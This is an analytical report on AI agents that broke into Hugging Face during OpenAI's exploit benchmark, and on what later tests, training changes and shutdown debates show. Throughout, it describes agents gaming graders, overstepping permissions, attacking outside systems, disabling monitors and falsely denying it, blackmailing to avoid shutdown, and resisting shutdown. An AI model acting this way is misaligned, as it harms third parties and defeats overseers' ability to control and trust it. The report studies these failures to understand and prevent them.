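Within hours of setting up the main board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how that scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer or its code, and for about 60 that was the main motive. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully. The two motives also often overlapped, since a record of an earlier attempt could show how the scorer had judged it.

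The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check their methods, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. According to OpenAI, some agents had the right flag for days while they continued the attack, which did not improve their scores.

This behavior fits Calvin's explanation. An agent aiming only to get the flag would have had no reason to go on, and one aiming to do the task as intended would not have calculated the flag. These agents were trying to satisfy a grader, which is what RL rewards. But some of their concern could also have come from the warning in their instructions that they would fail if they used another route.

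Agents often recognized that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Another hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to join, and one called what it saw "clearly unethical". The agents that refused almost certainly ran on the same models as the rest, so whether an agent took part depended on what it had read on the board, and when, as well as on its weights.

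### Other models did similar things

A defect peculiar to the research model doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack. Buck Shlegeris suggested that some of the models might have lacked alignment training, but GPT-5.6 Sol had presumably received some because it was on public sale. However, GPT-5.6 Sol agents were a small minority of the attackers and joined a message board that research-model agents had created. The July records alone don't show that the GPT-5.6 Sol agents would have attacked Hugging Face without that help.

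On July 19, agents running on the unreleased relative of Astra regained administrator access to Artifactory, using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI says this model had no part in the Hugging Face attack. Deactivating the research model earlier in July would not have removed the keys and code or prevented a different model from using them.

OpenAI distinguished this model from Astra by its late-stage training, which it says shapes much of a model's behavior. If later training can make closely related models behave so differently, Calvin was right to focus on training, and OpenAI could fix the problem by training its models differently.

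### Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra

OpenAI's best evidence that it had removed the cause comes from a test it built after the breach. OpenAI placed the hardest ExploitGym tasks, including impossible ones, in a simulated environment with tempting but forbidden targets, known as honeypots. It then measured how often a model went after the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests. OpenAI reported on September 1 that Astra never did, and that it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

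The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is evidence against the idea that the research model was the source of the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol was available to millions of people, and it pursued forbidden targets more than half the time in a test whose description by OpenAI mentions no message board or persuasive peers. OpenAI had removed the model's production safeguards and told it to develop exploits, so the figure is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

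Astra's result is good evidence that greater ability does not inevitably produce the behavior, since Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a related OpenAI test, an automated reviewer refused one of Astra's actions during office-type work, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

The zero result does not prove that the problem is fixed. Zero attempts in 100 runs, for example, would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July. If one agent in 1,000 had looked for a way out, a launch of 20,000 would have produced 20 such agents, and one was enough to start the message board.

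The test was also modeled on a breach that OpenAI had just studied in detail, and the company was training its models against the same kinds of behavior. Astra may have learned to avoid cheating in this situation without becoming more careful in general. It could also have recognized the test. And because it is better at cybersecurity, it had less need to cheat on tasks it could solve honestly.

The comparison can't show which change caused the improvement, because Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in capability and in many parts of their training, and OpenAI credits several long-running projects for it. OpenAI published no result for the research model on this test.

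OpenAI has not said whether the 56% attack rate came from the same test in which its products' instructions and harness cut attacks more than 100-fold. If so, those protections would have lowered the rate to about one run in 180.

Instructions can reduce a behavior, but they don't change the model's weights, so the underlying tendency remains when the model is run without them. OpenAI often runs models without such instructions in research, so the protection is weakest during training and testing, when the breach and the early incidents happened.

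### What OpenAI changed in training

In August OpenAI announced changes at several stages of training, which amounts to accepting much of Calvin's argument.

The most relevant change is that OpenAI is making wider use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward a model for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the example of 1,000 attempts at an impossible task, a model could now score by honestly reporting the problem, not only by cheating.

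OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from unverified agents and to stay within their permissions when they find exposed passwords. In pretraining, it is adding material about how unauthorized access can harm others and filtering out computer-generated text that could teach bad habits. It has promised to set thresholds for stepping in when a model misbehaves during a training run. It will also test models used only internally, including those that help train other models. A check before release would not have caught the research model, because it was never going to be released.

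In a statement that thezvi quoted, OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior "throughout all of training". Many of the methods were in development before July, so no clear date separates models with the old training from models with the new.

The plan depends on the quality of the graders. A grader that catches only clumsy cheating still rewards subtler cheating, and could teach a model to cheat less visibly. Rewarding a model for stopping is also risky, because the model might learn to call a hard task impossible and give up early. OpenAI wants its models to persist with difficult work, so it has to reward stopping only in some cases.

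OpenAI uses monitoring as well as training. It says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That monitoring might have prevented most of the damage, but it detects misbehavior without removing the cause.

### The cases published by mid-October

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. The earliest happened in January. Most happened in May or June, before the breach and the changes in training, so they can't show whether the changes worked.

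On September 16, OpenAI published the first six cases under its new disclosure framework, all from training or testing. They included attempts to hide mistakes and invent data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. OpenAI wrote at the time that it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer.

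The older cases help show whether the fault was limited to one model. On June 26, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that testers had not given it and used it to pay for something it needed to finish a task. Its reasoning considered whether it had permission, then described the funds as "effectively abandoned". This separate model was working on a separate task and exceeded its permissions in much the same way.

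An internal model that OpenAI described as "highly persistent" got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records. The description matches the research model, so this may be another example of the same model misbehaving. That makes the case less useful for judging whether shutting down that model removes the cause. It does show a weakness in the grading, because the automated grader did not consistently flag the behavior and marked some of the responses correct. Forlini notes that how a grader treats such behavior can affect whether it happens again.

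All four cases that OpenAI added in mid-October had happened in June, but the company did not know about three of them until August or September. Incidents from the autumn could take just as long to discover, so the dates do not show that misbehavior fell after the summer. Better monitoring should shorten the delay, but it will also catch cases that OpenAI would once have missed, so a rising count would not necessarily mean that its models were getting worse.

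One of the 19 cases came after the August announcement. On October 6, a model that OpenAI was using as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation. A single case is little evidence of how often this happens. But OpenAI's plan for reducing reward hacking relies on graders to judge how other models do their work, so a dishonest grader is a more serious problem than another dishonest agent.

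### Two October cases and GPT-6.1 Astra

On October 20, OpenAI described two more recent cases, both from coding work inside the company. In the first, on October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol turned off automatic security alerts while repairing a testing system. It treated an earlier instruction about not sending messages as permission to turn them off, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In the second, which OpenAI discovered on October 6, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a program's connection to its monitor while moving the program to a new system, then falsely told the user that it had not.

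Both cases happened after OpenAI had announced its new approach. The second involved Astra, the model that had scored zero on the honeypot test and had never tried to get around the automated reviewer. A good result in a simulated test evidently did not guarantee that Astra would leave oversight alone in real work.

The two cases differ from the July attack, though. The agents had ordinary coding jobs, and there is no sign that the jobs were impossible or that either agent tried to attack another company. OpenAI suggested that the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, in which the agents followed their instructions too single-mindedly. But it had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring, and said it had no "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also seen several other cases in which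 agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

If over-persistence is the right explanation, it still supports Calvin's position, because OpenAI had named persistence as one of the causes of the July breach and two newer models would have shown it too. But the false denial does not fit the word "benign" very well. An agent that had only misunderstood its instructions would have had no obvious reason to misreport its actions, unless it had also lost track of its own work.

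The deception and overstepping reported in GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, are further evidence that the problem outlasted the research model. Models can develop such faults for reasons other than rewarded cheating, so this does not establish the cause. OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, although its training had not prevented it.

### What would settle the question

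The most direct experiment would be for OpenAI to retrain the research model in two versions, starting from the same earlier weights. One would train on the original tasks and graders. The other would train on the same tasks after staff had repaired the broken ones and stopped the graders from rewarding the known shortcuts. Repairing the tasks would be better than deleting them, because deletion would also remove practice in useful skills, and a less skilled model might attack less only because it was less able to.

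Researchers would then run each version many times in a sealed environment, on both solvable and impossible tasks, and count how often it attacked forbidden targets. If Calvin is right, the version with repaired training should mostly avoid those targets even when its task is impossible. If impossible tasks alone are enough to cause the attacks, the two versions should attack about equally often. In further runs, researchers could add a simulated message board to measure how much encouragement from other agents raises the attack rate.

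The experiment would be expensive, and OpenAI would need to repeat the training several times because two runs with the same data can produce somewhat different models. A smaller model would be cheaper, but it might not be capable enough to find the shortcuts.

OpenAI could get a partial answer if it kept checkpoints from several points in the research model's training. It could give them all the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment. If later checkpoints tried to break out more often, that would tie the behavior to something in the training run. Later checkpoints would also be more capable, so researchers would need to count attempts instead of successes and compare the results with checkpoints from a run in which cheating was not known to have been rewarded.

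## What the shutdown may teach later models

Later models would train on accounts of how OpenAI treated the research model, and Andrew Curran feared they would learn from those accounts to hide an escape. His worry would apply even if OpenAI had completely removed the cause of the breakout. The argument has four steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Step | What has to be true | State of the evidence |
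|---|---|---|
| Accounts of the shutdown enter training data | Developers collect text written after July 2026 and leave these accounts in | Almost certain for some models |
| A later model learns that developers shut down models they catch | The accounts are common and consistent enough to teach a rule | Doubtful, because similar cases ended differently |
| The model acts on what it learned | It applies the story to itself, and further training does not override it | Experiments show that text about AI can change behavior, but they used far more text |
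| It responds by concealing | A shutdown would frustrate some goal it has, and hiding looks better than staying within bounds | Conjecture |

### Whether the story reaches later models

A company could filter coverage of the breach out of its training text, but a thorough filter removes a lot of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for text about AI and menacing fictional machines that flagged 9.3% of the study's main training text. A filter for this one event would remove far less, but it would probably miss retellings that leave out the names.

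Few models released by December 2026 could have learned the story in pretraining, because companies usually collect web text months before a release. OpenAI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in early August, so it had almost certainly finished most of that model's pretraining before the news broke. But an agent with web access can look the story up at any time.

The rule a model would draw from the shutdown is less clear. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale after the same attack, and it had earlier repaired and restored the mathematics model that escaped a sandbox. Anthropic and Meta, whose models also broke into outside systems, do not appear to have shut any of them down. A model that learned from all these cases would see that permanent deactivation is the exception. But writers may repeat the shutdown story more often than the others because it is more memorable.

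### How text about AI changes behavior

Tice and colleagues ran the experiment closest to what Curran describes. They trained four small language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. One got ordinary web text, and another got the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two got ordinary text plus millions of computer-written documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one model and well in those for the other.

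The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action was always tempting, for example because it would help an AI avoid shutdown or gain resources. Some scenarios matched the added documents, and others came from textbooks the researchers had held back.

| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, matching scenarios | Bad choices, held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
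| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of bad behavior | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of good behavior | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model's lower scores support the idea that models pick up behavior from what people write about AI. But adding more bad stories raised bad choices by only six percentage points on matching scenarios and had no effect on the others. After post-training, the later stage that turns a model into a usable assistant, the model trained on extra bad stories made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit of good stories lasted better. With a standard instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary one.

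There were about 2,800 bad stories on average for each matching scenario, and coverage of the Hugging Face breach could easily reach that number. But those stories appeared alongside similar ones about more than 2,600 other scenarios, and coverage of one shutdown would make up a far smaller share of a leading model's training data.

The stories also described what AI systems did and why, but not how their developers punished them. A model could learn from such text by imitation, coming to expect that an AI in this position behaves badly. Curran had in mind a more calculated response, in which a model works out what it should do from what happened to another model. If imitation is the stronger effect, reports of the breach may do more harm than reports of the shutdown, because the breach reports describe hundreds of agents breaking rules together.

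Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to test models much smaller than the leading ones, and they did not train the models with RL. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how a large agent would behave during a long task.

### The blackmail tests

In 2025, Anthropic published tests of larger models for what it calls agentic misalignment, in which the models took harmful actions in fictional workplaces. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the best-known scenario, in which a model could read emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models, threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. The blackmail rate reached 96% in some tests.

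Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers two explanations. Rewards in post-training might have accidentally encouraged the behavior, or the model might have learned it in pretraining and kept it. When the company ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model, misbehavior fell only slightly, so it now favors pretraining as the main source. It went further in a post on X, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). The post-training experiment fits that claim but does not show which kind of text was responsible.

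A different result is more useful for judging Curran's argument. Anthropic trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of this material resembled the blackmail scenario, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Although this improvement took a large dataset that Anthropic had designed for the purpose, the result makes it more plausible that text about AI could also make a model behave worse when it faces a shutdown.

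Anthropic says that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never resorted to blackmail in this test. But a model can do well on the test and still behave badly elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero after training on similar scenarios, yet it still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

### Whether later training would erase the lesson

Later training could also undo anything a model learned from news coverage. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that motives taught through documents can be surprisingly fragile. They had models choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. First they trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of rules instead of maximizing profit. Then they gave it 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter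 and maximizing profit meant choosing the same ship.

When the charter and profit later favored different ships, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with only 164 of the examples changed to favor profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. Yet in conversation, the retrained model endorsed the charter about as often as the original had. Similarly, asking a future model what it thinks about the research model's shutdown would reveal little about what it would do in the same position.

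RL also weakened the effect. In a version of the experiment with a different model, the documents increased charter-following by 34% after training on examples, but by only 8% after RL without written reasoning. Leading models go through a lot of RL, so a weak lesson from news articles might not last. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that beliefs taught through documents did not protect models against the wider misbehavior that can follow reward hacking.

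Anthropic got a more encouraging result for this kind of teaching. Versions of a small Claude model that started out better behaved than others remained so throughout an RL run. But that run used tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so the rewards and the documents encouraged the same behavior. In the ship experiment, the conflict came from a few of the worked examples, not from RL rewards.

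These results suggest that later training matters more than reading about the shutdown. If a model learns from that reading to hide things, RL that penalizes hiding may undo the lesson. A model that has never read about the shutdown can still learn to hide things if RL rewards undetected cheating.

### How models respond to a shutdown

Curran's conclusion also requires that a later model have some reason to avoid being switched off. A model trying to finish a task has such a reason even if it does not fear death, because it must keep running to finish.

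Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested this, and Thorstad summarizes the results. Thirteen models worked through a list of math problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a notice that running the command again would start a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer more problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

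Much of the resistance seems to have come from unclear instructions. The models had a job to finish, and the basic setup included no instruction that the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting entirely and o3 resisted in 2% of runs. Grok 4 still resisted in 72%, and its rate fell to 2% only when the researchers specified that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else.

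Google DeepMind's interpretability team then explained to three leading models that complying meant continuing to request problems as normal, and their resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told them the reason for the shutdown was to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. This counts against Curran, since the models complied after reading that they were about to be destroyed. But they were doing harmless math under clear instructions, and had done nothing wrong that they might want to hide.

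Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 show that a model's response to being replaced can depend on its successor. The model argued for its continued existence, especially if its successor would not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means but turned to harmful ones when the scenario left it no other option.

Thorstad argues that although staying switched on helps with many goals, a model may also care about what people want, and that could outweigh its reasons to resist shutdown. Whether a model would resist therefore depends on all its goals and how it weighs them, which nobody can yet reliably determine.

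### Whether the lesson would be concealment

If a later model did learn that developers shut down models they catch, and cared about it, the simplest response would be not to break out. Curran assumes that it would break out anyway and hide the breakout, which makes sense only if it badly wanted something outside and thought it could avoid detection. None of the experiments above tested how a story about punishment affects a model's willingness to confess.

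Models already conceal things for reasons unrelated to the shutdown. In October, a GPT-6 Astra agent falsely denied that it had disconnected a program from its monitor, and the model's pretraining almost certainly predated coverage of the shutdown. Anthropic found agents in simulated workplaces altering records and hiding a code change.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further experiment, in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments that were open to cheating. The resulting model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task. It also broke out of simulated sandboxes and attacked simulated outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. So rewarded cheating can produce evasion without any story about a shutdown,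 which supports Nathan Calvin's explanation more than Curran's. If later models do conceal more, researchers will therefore struggle to tell whether news coverage contributed.

Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on different invented news stories. In one set, a developer catches a model breaking out and permanently deactivates it. In another, a model reports its own escape, and the developer repairs it and puts it back to work. The researchers would then give each copy a task in which it is likely to break a rule, ask what happened, and count the honest answers before and after RL. Tice and colleagues have released their models and documents, which would help with a small version of the test, but the models are too weak for realistic agent tasks.

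### Anthropic's promise to keep model weights

In November 2025, eight months before the breach, Anthropic adopted a policy partly to reduce this kind of risk. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their development and use when it retires them, and to record any preferences they have about future models, though it did not promise to act on those preferences.

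Anthropic gave four reasons. In tests, some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. Models might also have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic called the most speculative reason. Anthropic wants to train models to accept retirement more calmly, and it thinks making retirement less alarming will also help.

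In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardize the interviews and give more support to users attached to a model. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

When Anthropic promised to preserve model weights, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise went beyond anything seen at other AI labs. OpenAI made no similar commitment about the research model in its statements on the breach, although it appears to have kept the weights. Anthropic's policy might not have covered such a model, because only a few OpenAI staff used it, which might not count as significant internal use. The policy also would not have prevented the shutdown, because it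 only requires storing the weights.

### What Anthropic and Meta did with their own models

Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure on July 21. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The models had been told to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet accessible. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

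Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it first saw signs of the problem, and paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. It does not appear to have shut down any of the four models. One was an internal research model that Anthropic did not plan to release, so it is the closest counterpart to the model OpenAI shut down. Another, Claude Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Outside partners still had access to Mythos 5 at the end of August.

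Anthropic could still run the models, so it learned things that transcripts alone could not have shown. The internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. But when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same transcript, it usually kept attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck. Anthropic also built a simulated version of one incident, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

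Meta disclosed its case on August 5. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organization's systems during a test run by Irregular, the outside company that had also built Anthropic's tests. A letter published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) raised questions about Meta's containment, its monitoring and how it decides to relax safeguards for a test. According to Osmonbekov's *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (2026), Meta promised a full retrospective. It does not appear to have announced that it was withdrawing the model. Meta had moved on to a newer version by September 2, when it published *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026).

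The incidents differed in ways that may justify the different responses. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) noted that configuration errors gave the Anthropic and Meta models internet access, while OpenAI's agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out. Each Claude model worked alone, whereas about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined one attack. Anthropic could fix the configuration errors and keep studying its models, but OpenAI did not yet have a sandbox it could trust.

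### The case for the shutdown

The agents' published reasoning is mostly about passing a test and shows little sign of concern for survival. Hugging Face reached the same view from its own logs, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its incidents. If later models are similar, the threat of deactivation may not matter much to them. But written reasoning is an imperfect guide to a model's motives. Anthropic first said that its models attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation after finding that Mythos 5 behaved much the same when the evidence against a simulation was stronger. A model that pursues only its score can also have a reason to hide, if getting caught would mean losing the score.

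OpenAI seems to have kept the weights, which helps somewhat because a later model that learned this would know the shutdown was reversible. However, most coverage repeats the word "permanently", and the details about storage are in a technical report. Stored weights also might do little to reassure a model whose goal was to finish a task.

The strongest reason for the shutdown is that keeping the research model in use to avoid setting a bad example would have exposed other people to a known risk in order to reduce a speculative one. It might also have taught later models that breaking out has no consequences. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, thezvi wrote that one clear test of OpenAI was whether it would scrap the model completely and start again.

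The same post warned against punishing AI companies for disclosing such incidents, because that would give them a reason to disclose less. This is Curran's argument applied to companies. It needs fewer assumptions there because executives certainly read the news and care what happens to their firms.

OpenAI can address Curran's concern more easily through what it says than through which models it runs. It could explain that it shut the model down because its sandboxes had failed, and describe what would have to change before the model was used again. It could also visibly treat a model that stops and reports a problem better than one that hides it, and publish examples. Tice and colleagues found in their experiments that adding good stories worked much better than removing bad ones.
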